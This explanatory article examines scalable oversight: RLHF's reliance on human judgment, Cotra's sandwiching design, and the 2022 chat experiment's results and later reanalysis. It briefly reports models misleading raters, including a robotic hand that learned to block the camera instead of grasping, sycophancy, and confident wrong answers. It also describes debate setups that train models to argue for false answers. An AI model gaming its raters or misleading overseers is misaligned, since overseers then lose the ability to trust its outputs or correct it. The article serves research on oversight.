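# Plain conversation with a language model as a baseline for scalable oversight

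## What is scalable oversight, and why test it with a plain conversation?

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system in a way that stays reliable even when the system knows more than its overseers or is more skilled at the task. Most proposed methods are elaborate, such as having models argue against each other or training one model to find faults in another's work. The simplest is to let a person talk freely with the model and then decide what to believe. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this method at the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They found that people who talked with the model answered hard questions more accurately than the model alone or than they did unaided. Their procedure has become known as a baseline, and what it can show depends on the purpose of oversight and how oversight can be tested.

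### Training on human judgments

After its first round of training, a language model does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with several more kinds of training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made ChatGPT possible.

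RLHF has three steps. Developers first train the language model to follow users' requests. Next, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they think is best, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Then the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

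All of this assumes, as Lambert says openly, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That's often true, but a preference records only which of two answers the judge preferred, and both may be wrong.

Human raters are no longer the only source of the signal. In mathematics, a program can often check the result. AI models also do much of the rating. By Lambert's figures, an AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human preference costs around a dollar or more. Lambert thinks AI ratings have still not replaced human data. Somebody also still has to find out whether the AI rater is any good.

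Human feedback becomes unreliable when people cannot tell the better answer from the worse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) collects cases of this. In one, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they could take as much time as they wanted. In another, raters were training a robotic hand to grasp an object, but they judged it from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because the raters could not tell this from reaching for it.

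Casper and colleagues class rating mistakes as tractable when they come from boredom, haste or payment by the item. They class two other problems as fundamental: people judge hard tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time, and a model can mislead them. The reward model learns what people approve of, so when people prefer a worse answer, training pushes the language model toward it. The language model may learn to sound confident when it is wrong, or to agree with what the user already believes (sycophancy).

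This also happens in ordinary commercial training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code, then ran them on ChatGPT training data already rated "flawless". The critics found hundreds of errors, even though most of the data wasn't code.

### Two meanings of the term

The term "scalable oversight" is older than chat assistants, and its meaning has changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were using it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

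Lacking time is a different problem from lacking knowledge. A reviewer may not have time to check ten thousand lines of competent AI-written code, or may not know enough to check a proof in a field she never studied. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the shortage of time will become a problem first, because the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. Conversation with a model can at best help with a lack of knowledge. It makes the shortage of time worse, since someone has to talk through every question.

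Conversation experiments address scalable oversight in the 2022 sense, which is hard to test because researchers can't tell whether the oversight worked unless someone can tell whether the model is right.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a post she wrote in a personal capacity while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She started with the example of getting health advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. GPT-3 had been trained on a huge amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit would. By default, though, it imitated those strangers. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice out of it, and how they would know when they had.

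Cotra proposed choosing tasks where the model already outperforms some people but falls short of others. The model sits between these two groups, which is why the approach is called "sandwiching", and the more capable group can check what the less capable group achieved. In one of her examples, researchers first train a model to write short functions, using demonstrations and feedback from expert engineers. Then they try to match that performance using a process that people who can't code can carry out. In another, a model translates between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other.

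She also wanted "fuzzy" tasks, her term for tasks that no formula or program can score. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player without anyone having to judge its moves, because the rules of Go determine who won. Giving advice and writing long answers to physics questions are fuzzy tasks because no such rules exist for them.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental procedure with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and want it done properly, but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most of that knowledge or skill, but no one can rely on the model to use it as they want. The experts can't take part for most of the experiment, although they could do all the supervision themselves.

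In the medical version, a group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only appropriate advice. They can prompt or retrain it, but they can't ask a clinician or open a medical textbook, because existing expert writing counts as expert help. An obvious first attempt is to ask the model each question in many different ways and accept only the answers it gives consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. That might work, but the model could also consistently repeat a debunked claim it learned from many web pages. The non-clinicians keep trying until they are convinced that the model is behaving well, a process called the inner loop. Clinicians look at the advice only after this loop ends, and compare the model with one that they have carefully supervised themselves.

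The outer loop repeats the exercise with different oversight methods. It ends with researchers judging whether any method of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often the methods fail and how much harm the failures would do. Researchers ultimately want a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no clinicians will be able to mark the result when a model surpasses all experts.

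The experiment therefore resembles the future problem only because it bans expert help. In the comments under her post, Cotra agreed with a reader that experts should be "completely and totally absent from the training process", and said she should have stressed this more. The ban also covers the tools, because a researcher who knows medicine would be supplying expertise by designing the questions that the non-clinicians ask.

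One commenter doubted that anyone could solve a sandwiching problem. He argued that business owners who know what they want and lawyers who know contract law have faced a version of it for centuries, and that an owner who is also an expert in contracts would still usually get a better contract. He also expected the typical failure to be work that looks good to its supervisors but isn't. Both points concern how hard it is to succeed at sandwiching. They don't undermine the design, because the experts who check the work at the end are there to catch that failure. Cotra agreed that the danger was a major one, and thought attempts at sandwiching could spur the conceptual progress that a solution needs.

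It is less clear what happens once models surpass the best experts, because the sandwich then has no top layer of humans more capable than the model. Cotra's working assumption was that if the same tools help people at several levels of ability, across several fields, there is no particular reason for them to stop working when the model slightly surpasses the best human, though she said she was very unsure about this stage. The assumption is much less plausible for a model far ahead of the experts than for one slightly ahead.

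### Two shortcuts

No one had run a sandwiching experiment when Bowman and colleagues began theirs. They ran a reduced version with two changes, which they call relaxations.

The first is a static model, which participants can talk to but can't retrain or look inside. That makes the experiment far easier to run, but it rules out many methods of oversight that might have worked. It also changes what counts as success, because Cotra wanted a model that performs well by itself, while a chat experiment produces good answers from a person and a model together. Bowman and colleagues consider a success under this limit nearly as good as evidence from a full experiment, because researchers could go on to train the model on the pairs' answers, though they did not try this themselves. Failure would be harder to interpret, since participants who could retrain the model might have succeeded.

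The other relaxation replaces experts with answer keys. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from existing tests, so scoring took no expert time. Without experts, however, they could not measure the best performance the same model could have reached under expert supervision, which is the natural ceiling for the comparison. A question with four options and one correct answer is also close to the opposite of the fuzzy tasks Cotra had in mind. Such questions are fairly common on the web, so the model had to some extent trained on the task already. The test does not cover advice, where two defensible answers may differ and a third may be subtly dangerous.

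### What a baseline is for

Bowman and colleagues called chat a "trivial" strategy and chose it as an obvious starting point, without expecting it to be the best approach to safety. A person in conversation can ask for facts and definitions, repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, and weigh the replies against common sense. Chat makes a good baseline because it is simple and requires building nothing new, so any more elaborate procedure has to outperform it to justify the extra work.

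The costlier ones include these:

- In debate, two models (or one model playing both parts) argue for opposing answers before a judge, the person who must decide which answer is right.
- In critique assistance, a model points out possible flaws in another model's output to the person who has to rate it.
- In market making, a single model produces whatever arguments would most change a judge's mind, until the judge's view settles.

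Full debate needs a training objective that pits the two sides against each other, and critique assistance needs a trained critic. Suppose, with invented figures, that unaided people get 50% of a set of questions right, the model alone gets 65%, and people who watch a debate get 74%. Debate beats both, but if people who simply chat with the model get 75%, the additional training and the second debater haven't improved accuracy over plain conversation.

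The two lower figures in that example matter as much as the comparison with debate. A person who chats with the model and does no better than she would unaided has gained nothing from it. If she does worse than the model alone, her part in the process is doing harm, and whoever wants correct answers should take the model's and leave her out. (The model's own score also moves with the way researchers prompt it, so a lazy prompt flatters the human.)

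Beating both reference points is hard. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the case for combining them rests on people and models making different kinds of errors. Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the 2022 chat participants did beat both, while other research on human-AI collaboration has found that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

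A common baseline is especially useful because researchers have had trouble comparing their proposals. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, complain that experiments on debate do not carry over to other schemes, and they propose a shared measure of how much a scheme favours truth-telling over deception. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, considers it premature to rank debate against other schemes for AI agents in production. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a scheme in production.

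Debate deliberately gives the model on the wrong side of a question an incentive to make the best case for a false answer, and market making may do the same. Bowman and colleagues consider this an advantage for research, because even a normally helpful model will then behave like a capable and misleading one. An assistant in a plain conversation makes many mistakes, but it isn't assigned a wrong answer to defend.

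## What did the 2022 chat experiment do, and what did it find?

The assistant in the 2022 experiment was a language model with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be helpful but, unlike similar models, it had not also been trained to avoid harmful answers. For the experiment to work, the model had to do better than an unaided person but still make frequent mistakes. Bowman and colleagues expected this on two existing multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY, whose questions each have four options and a known answer.

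### Exam questions and unread stories

MMLU is a collection of exam questions that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, and many of the questions come from practice exams. One question is which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's blood results after thyroid surgery. Bowman's team expected the model to know many facts that their participants didn't but to be poor at putting them together, so the participants could help with the reasoning.

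QuALITY is a reading comprehension test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues built from long passages, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles (*QuALITY*, 2021). They paid writers to read each passage in full before writing questions about it, then gave other people 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text. Most of these hurried readers got about half of the questions wrong, so finding a keyword often isn't enough to answer a question. In the chat experiment, participants had five minutes for a question about a text that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

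The two tests put people at a disadvantage in different ways. An MMLU participant who had never studied property law could not answer a question about it however long she thought, and she could check what the model said only against her own knowledge and its other replies. A QuALITY participant could have answered if she had been allowed to finish the story, and she could search the story for whatever the model claimed.

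### What the participants did

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each test, and paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without the model, the web or any other resource. The published figures cover only four people per test, because the researchers excluded one person from each who had scored far above everyone else without help.

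Participants chatted with the model in a window beside the question. The model received the question and options only if the participant typed them in, though on QuALITY the interface gave it the passage as the first message. With each answer, participants chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a blind guess among four options) to 100%. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's input but kept it on the participant's screen. The researchers had noticed that the model's later replies tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes, so a fresh conversation gave the participant a better chance of catching them.

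After each answer, the participant saw which option was correct. People overseeing a model on questions that nobody can yet answer would not have this feedback. Bowman and colleagues accepted this compromise because they wanted participants to try more ways of questioning the model and learn which ones worked. Accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the work to the second. Everyone did the assisted questions first, so practice would have raised the unaided scores and made the model look less useful, while fatigue would have had the opposite effect.

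Participants could talk to the assistant however they liked, but their instructions included some coaching. The instructions said that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right, and that the researchers hoped for 80 or 90%. The instructions also suggested techniques such as asking for quotations or for the best arguments for and against each option, and having the model criticise its earlier replies.

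### Accuracy

The researchers measured the model alone in three ways. In the plainest, they gave it the question and options and took whichever letter it rated most probable. On MMLU they also tried showing it five solved questions first. The third method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times. A reward model picked the best version, and the assistant then answered on the basis of that reasoning. (On MMLU this method included the five solved questions too.)

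| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four unaided people, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, after five solved questions | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 written-out reasonings | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
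| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, an unaided person and the model asked directly each got 57.2% right, and a person talking with the model got 75.4%. On QuALITY, the person with the model also did much better than either alone. The advantage over the model depends heavily on how the researchers prompted it. Assisted people were about 18 points ahead on both tests when the model was asked directly, but about 10 points ahead when it was prompted with the best automatic method.

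The weighted vote combines the answers of all four people. Someone who chose option B with 60% confidence counts as giving B a probability of 60% and each of the other three options about 13%. The researchers multiplied the four people's probabilities for each option and took the option with the highest product. Someone who is only guessing gives every option 25% and so doesn't affect the outcome.

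The paper's most quoted figure comes from these votes. Bowman and colleagues write that help from the model raised people's performance by up to 36 points, which is the gap on QuALITY between the assisted vote (86.0%) and the unaided vote (50.0%). This is the largest of four possible comparisons. The vote on MMLU gained only 12 points, and one person working with the model gained about 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU. The individual gains better indicate how much a conversation with the model would help one person.

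Voting added nine points to the assisted scores on QuALITY but less than three on MMLU. A likely reason is that the MMLU participants all relied on the same model and couldn't check its facts, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Voting can't correct a mistake that most voters share. The QuALITY participants could each go back to the text.

The experiment was small. When a vote gets 78 of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about eight points either way. Individuals' ten-point lead over the best automatic method isn't far outside that kind of margin, though it appeared on both tests, and every participant in the analysis scored above 71% with the model. The assisted and unaided questions were separate random samples, so one set may have been harder. That could explain several points of the gain over unaided work, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 18 or 28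 points.

Both expert figures are less reliable than they look. The MMLU figure of 89.8% is an estimate, because nobody took the whole test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score for exams that published one and made an educated guess for the rest. They also reported that ordinary crowdworkers got 34.5% right. Bowman's team seem to have missed this result, since they write that they know of no other human scores on MMLU. The unaided participants in Bowman's experiment got 57.2%, so these "non-experts" were fairly capable. For the QuALITY figure, Pang and colleagues had three new readers, who weren't specialists, answer 367 questions with no time limit and took the majority answer.

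For oversight, how the pairs beat the model matters more than by how much. Bowman's team call a model misaligned on a task if it has most of the knowledge and skill it needs but still performs poorly when simply asked. They interpret the results as showing that people got more out of the model than it gave when asked directly, and so as initial evidence of some misalignment in this sense. The scores alone can't establish that, because the person may have supplied the missing knowledge. A later reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* found signs that this happened on MMLU.

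### Confidence

An overseer also has to know which answers to trust. If she is unsure of the answers that turn out to be wrong, she can hold them back or pay an expert to check them. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct.

To measure calibration error, Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five groups, centred on the five confidence levels participants could choose. For each group, they took the difference between stated confidence and accuracy. If people were right 39% of the time when they said 42%, that group's error was 3 points. The calibration error is the average of these differences, so lower is better. It ignores direction, so an underconfident person and an overconfident one can have the same score.

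On MMLU, the calibration error was 6 for unaided people, 6 for the model asked directly, and 12 for people with the model. People who talked with the model gave more correct answers but were worse at judging which of their answers were correct. On QuALITY, the error fell from 17 for unaided people to 7 for people with the model.

Average confidence helps explain why the two tests went in opposite directions. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4%, so people went from slightly underrating themselves to overrating themselves. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 48.6% to 76.8%. Readers who had seen only small parts of a story underrated their guesses without the model, but with its help their confidence came close to their accuracy.

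The votes were more overconfident than the individuals, with a calibration error of 18 on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 votes had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right. On QuALITY, 89 votes had the maximum confidence, and 88% of those were right. Multiplying probabilities quickly produces near-certainty. If three people each give the same option 80%, the product rule puts it above 99% once the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. That would be reasonable if the three had reached their views independently, but here they had all consulted the same model.

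By these figures, about 16 of the 22 wrong votes on MMLU carried maximum confidence. If a supervisor had sent an expert only the questions on which the vote was less than certain, the expert would have seen 16 questions and caught about 6 errors, and the other 16 or so errors would have gone through. The researchers expected that calibration training would have improved these results, and perhaps accuracy too, because the votes would then have given each person a more suitable weight.

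### How people questioned the model

Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Those on QuALITY, which was timed, averaged 6.3 turns and almost no resets. The researchers read the transcripts and the notes that participants shared, which show how people came to use the model.

The MMLU participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust it on long chains of reasoning and especially on arithmetic. Many found it best to ask for definitions and specific facts before showing the model the whole question. One wrote that this kept them from being "primed into believing false answers". Bowman's team connects this to a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that people working with an AI do worse when they see its answer before trying the problem themselves.

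Another technique was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation after each one. If the model called two incompatible options true, the participant knew that at least one reply was wrong. One participant thought the narrow format also gave the model less opportunity to invent plausible context to support its answer. Other participants had the model work through a problem step by step, or used several methods on the same question and compared the results.

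In one transcript that Bowman and colleagues picked at random, the question described a deed limiting later buyers of some farmland to single-family houses on plots of at least two acres, and asked what kind of provision this was. The participant first asked without giving the options, and the model called it a restrictive covenant, which wasn't one of them. After a reset, the participant asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and then which of these would cover a limit on plot size. The model chose the negative covenant, a promise not to do something. After another reset, the participant gave it the full question with all four options and got the same answer, which was correct. Someone with no legal training can judge whether such definitions fit the deed, even though she can't verify the definitions themselves.

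On QuALITY, people used the model largely as a search tool. They asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story to check that it was real. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned something distinctive that they could search for, such as a radium gun. Once they had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for example by asking why a character was not at a party instead of whether he was there. The model was less useful for questions about interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to make things up.

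The model could also be badly wrong about plain facts. One participant had to identify the downside, apart from the cost, of a night that a space patrolman called Dennis spent in a pleasure house. When the participant asked for the relevant passage, the model said the visit had let a pirate escape, but the passage it gave was about Dennis rereading a letter and didn't mention a pirate. The participant also asked whether Dennis ever gets mugged, a detail from one of the wrong options. The model said yes, then described a space battle with no mugging. The participant went on to ask about the girlfriend, the drugs and the rehab mentioned in the options, and picked the right answer.

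The transcripts don't show which of these methods raised accuracy, because participants chose their own and nobody compared them. Several had also been in the instructions. Bowman and colleagues point out that some were simple and systematic enough to automate, which might get the same improvement from the model.

### A false claim that survived cross-checking

Bowman's team also published a conversation that misled a participant who had used these methods. The question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologists Kurt Lewin, Ronald Lippitt and Ralph White: laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, or a mix of laissez-faire and democratic.

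The participant began by asking what the experiment was. According to the model, Lewin had watched preschool children play with blocks under autocratic or democratic rules, and those under democratic rules had been more cooperative and more satisfied. This answer didn't cover output, so the participant started a new conversation and asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work. The model said no, and that democratic groups had been the most productive, followed by autocratic groups and then laissez-faire groups. The participant reset again and asked the same about authoritarian leadership. The model again said no, because a "participative" style had done best and authoritarian leadership had been the least effective, and the participant chose democratic leadership as the answer.

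The correct answer was authoritarian. *Leadership Styles*, a short summary of White and Lippitt's 1960 account, describes ten-year-old boys who met after school in clubs of five. The boys did more work under autocratic leaders, but their work was more original and their motivation stronger under democratic ones. The children in the first of the studies were about eleven and made masks, and none of the studies involved preschoolers or blocks.

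The participant had followed good practice by asking for background first, then testing two options separately and resetting the conversation in between. But the model gave the same false answer each time on the point that decided the question. A reset doesn't change what the model learned in training, so asking again catches only errors that vary between replies.

The replies conflicted. Autocratic groups came second in one and last in the other, and in the last reply the winning "participative" style was different from democratic leadership. The participant also never tested the democratic option by itself. A more careful reader might have noticed these problems and become less confident, but she still would not have learned that the correct answer was authoritarian, because no reply supported that answer.

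The error may come from the way people retell the study. Billig, in *Kurt Lewin's leadership studies and his legacy to social psychology*, argues that later writers turned it into a moral fable in which democracy is good and autocracy bad. When they do mention that autocratic groups worked more, they tend to follow it immediately with a "but" that plays it down. Many textbooks also say that autocratic groups were more aggressive, although by Billig's reckoning they had by far the lowest average aggression in the original figures. We don't know which texts this model was trained on, but a model trained on many such retellings could easily repeat their version. Most readers would also like that version to be true, so a participant's common sense would have been little protection against the error.

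### What the researchers did not claim

Bowman and colleagues do not think their results justify concluding that plain conversation will be good enough for overseeing more capable systems. One of their six reasons is that they simplified the experiment by using multiple-choice questions and not retraining the model. Another is that the model had already been trained on this kind of question, whereas oversight will matter most when people ask a model for something unlike what it was trained to do.

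Showing participants the correct answer after every question is a more serious problem than their tiny improvement over time suggests, because it let them see how reliable their method was. Part of an overseer's job is to decide when a method has become reliable enough to use. The instructions had also told participants roughly how often the model was right. The researchers planned to let people in later experiments practise on a different task from the one they would be tested on.

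The researchers removed the two best participants from the comparison. Unaided, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both above the model's best result. The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two they concluded that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They left them out because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply. Including them would have raised the unaided averages, the baseline for measuring any gain, to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The researchers acknowledge that the removal also makes it harder to see cases in which the model doesn't help at all. One would expect to find such cases among people who already know the answers.

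Another limitation is that conversation reveals only what the model will say when asked. The model may have relevant information that would take other incentives, or tools for examining its internal workings, to bring out. The researchers think it plausible that overseeing very capable systems will depend on such information.

The last reason is the error rate. People sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence, and sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible and they knew too little to check. Bowman and colleagues consider the results too weak to support using the method where the stakes are high.

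## Did participants evaluate the model's answers or add knowledge of their own?

Suppose someone takes an exam with a friend who studied different subjects. She answers the questions she knows and copies her friend's answers to the rest. She will score higher than either of them would have alone, even though she hasn't checked any of her friend's answers.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants in the 2022 chat experiment may similarly have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others without evaluating them. This strategy, called selective deference, works if the person and the model each know things the other doesn't.

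The usual standard for a successful human-AI team doesn't distinguish selective deference from good judgment. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formalizes this standard as complementary performance, which a team has if its error is lower than both the person's and the AI's. The 2022 pairs meet this standard on both tests, but so does the exam cheat. An overseer needs to do more than meet it, because the questions that call for oversight are the ones she can't answer herself, and on those selective deference means accepting whatever the model says.

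Recchia and colleagues say that selective deference may account for some of the gain on MMLU, the exam questions, but concede that it doesn't explain the result on QuALITY, the reading test with a five-minute limit. They conclude that the gains "did not necessarily arise from critical assessment" of the model's responses.

### Longer conversations, worse answers

Their evidence comes from the original transcripts and from a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. For each question, they counted the participant's messages and compared conversations that ended in a right answer with those that ended in a wrong one.

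| Average messages sent by the participant | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were wrong more often. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. On QuALITY, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

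On MMLU, more questioning of the model was associated with worse answers, although one might expect better ones if cross-examination exposed the model's mistakes. Participants did best when they didn't consult the model, presumably because they already knew the answer. This pattern is consistent with selective deference, in which participants rely on the model only when they don't know the answer themselves.

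But hard questions would produce the same pattern. People stop immediately when they know the answer and ask again when they get two conflicting replies. Long conversations are therefore more common on questions that are difficult for the person, the model or both, and people get more of those questions wrong even if every extra message helps a little. Resets have the same problem, since people used them when they suspected the model had made a mistake.

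The analysis in *Confirmation bias* doesn't adjust for question difficulty. All four participants answered the same 100 questions, so one could check, for each question, whether the people who asked more about it did worse than the people who asked less. The tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent observations, though they involve only four people and 100 questions, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

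The lack of a pattern on QuALITY doesn't settle the question either. Recchia and colleagues point out that nobody knows the answers to questions about a story they haven't read, so selective deference would have been little use there. That's plausible, but a five-minute timer also limits how much a hard question can lengthen a conversation, so the pattern might have disappeared on QuALITY even if difficulty caused all of it on MMLU.

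The conversations were also much longer than selective deference requires. Someone following it strictly would send no messages about a question she could answer herself and one message about any other. Participants sent an average of four or five messages per MMLU question they answered correctly.

Even after a long conversation, a participant may simply accept the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues published two MMLU transcripts that they had picked at random. One is the conversation about the farmland deed. The other is about why the sociologist Max Weber said that all knowledge is "value-relevant". That participant asked the question twice without giving the answer options, resetting the conversation in between, and then pasted in all four. Both participants ended by giving the model the full question and choosing the same option as the model, which was correct. Their earlier questions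 may have given them good reason to trust that answer, but they might have scored the same by asking once and copying the answer.

### What selective deference would have scored

Neither team calculated how well selective deference would have done, but the published scores are enough for a rough illustration. Assume that people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right:

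unaided accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25

Unaided people got 57.2% on MMLU, which makes *k* about 0.43. Now let them defer to the model instead of guessing. If the model is right on a share *m* of the questions:

accuracy with deference = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

The model also got 57.2% when asked directly, so this gives 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. The participants actually got 75.4%.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
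|---|---|---|
| Share of questions people know (*k*) | 43% | 31% |
| Deferring to the model as asked directly | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Deferring to the model at its best automatic score | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Observed, one person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The close match on MMLU is limited evidence that participants simply deferred to the model. On QuALITY, simple deference predicts a score almost five points too low. The gap closes if we assume participants drew out answers as good as the model's best automatic score, but the same assumption predicts a score five points too high on MMLU. Participants may not have been able to reach the best automatic score on MMLU, since the model had some help there from five solved questions. Still, deference matches the results on both tests only if we use a different model score for each. And someone who gets better answers from a model by questioning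 it well is already doing more than deferring.

The estimate of *k* is also uncertain, because it comes from four people and a separate sample of 100 questions. Selective deference would give about 71% if the true unaided score were 50%, and about 79% if it were 64%. Many explanations could produce a score in that range.

### Do people know what they know?

The calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they know the answers to. For every tenth of those questions that they fail to recognise and so leave to the model, their MMLU score falls by almost two points.

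Unaided people were well calibrated on MMLU but not on QuALITY. Selective deference requires people to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and calibration doesn't quite measure that. Someone who said "57%" about every MMLU question would be almost perfectly calibrated but would have no idea which ones to hand over to the model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) make the same point about using confidence to choose between human and AI answers in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

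Participants' knowledge is also rarely all or nothing. A participant who can't name the right answer may still be able to rule out two of the four options. She would get half of such questions right by guessing between the remaining two, and the formula would count a third of all such questions as known. If the model's answer is an option she has ruled out, she can use her own knowledge to evaluate that answer and reject it. The two explanations overlap in such cases, so the gain can't be divided neatly between them.

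### Do people and models miss the same questions?

The calculation also assumes that the model is no more likely to be right on questions people know the answer to than on the rest. In practice, questions that are easy for people tend to be easy for the model too.

Shi and colleagues compared people with AI models on 3,957 items from eight datasets relevant to AI safety. Groups of three unaided raters, voting together, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items. If their errors had been unrelated, that share would have been about 22%.

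Such an overlap would make selective deference less effective. Suppose that in 2022 the model was right on 70% of the MMLU questions people knew and on about 48% of the others, which still averages to 57.2%. Selective deference would then score about 70%. The other five points of the observed score could come from participants evaluating the model's answers, or from their own reasoning, since Bowman's team had expected people to be better than the model at putting facts together. A participant who got reliable definitions from the model could work out the answer herself without already knowing it or having much skill at catching errors.

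Researchers have since tried something close to selective deference by having a program choose between human and AI answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. One of its two most successful rules chose the human answer only if the person's confidence was high enough and the model's was low enough, and otherwise chose the model's answer. This rule scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. Even a program that always chose correctly would have gained only about nine points, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items.

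Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement but did no better. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best-performing rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. If selective deference produced most of the 18-point gain in 2022, either those participants were unusually good at knowing when to rely on themselves, or their knowledge happened to cover what that model didn't know very well.

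### Signs that people did evaluate

The best evidence that participants evaluated the model's answers comes from QuALITY, where they could check its claims against the story. In the conversation about the space patrolman, the participant chose the correct option even though the model's answers had supported a detail from a wrong option.

MMLU participants also noticed some mistakes in the model's reasoning. They found that it reliably changed its assumptions when they corrected it, so it stayed useful after going wrong. But it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings just as readily, so its agreement with a correction wasn't independent evidence that the correction was right.

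Later studies give less reason for optimism about people catching errors, though their participants saw suggested answers instead of conversing freely with the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Most of the benefit came from adopting correct suggestions rather than rejecting wrong ones.

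Suggestions can even make people give up answers they would have got right. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who saw the candidates were right only 20.6% of the time. On the items Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely moved even though people were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. (Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.)

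This is also a problem for selective deference, which requires people to keep the answers they know when the model disagrees. The MMLU participants who asked the model for definitions before showing it the whole question may have protected themselves from this.

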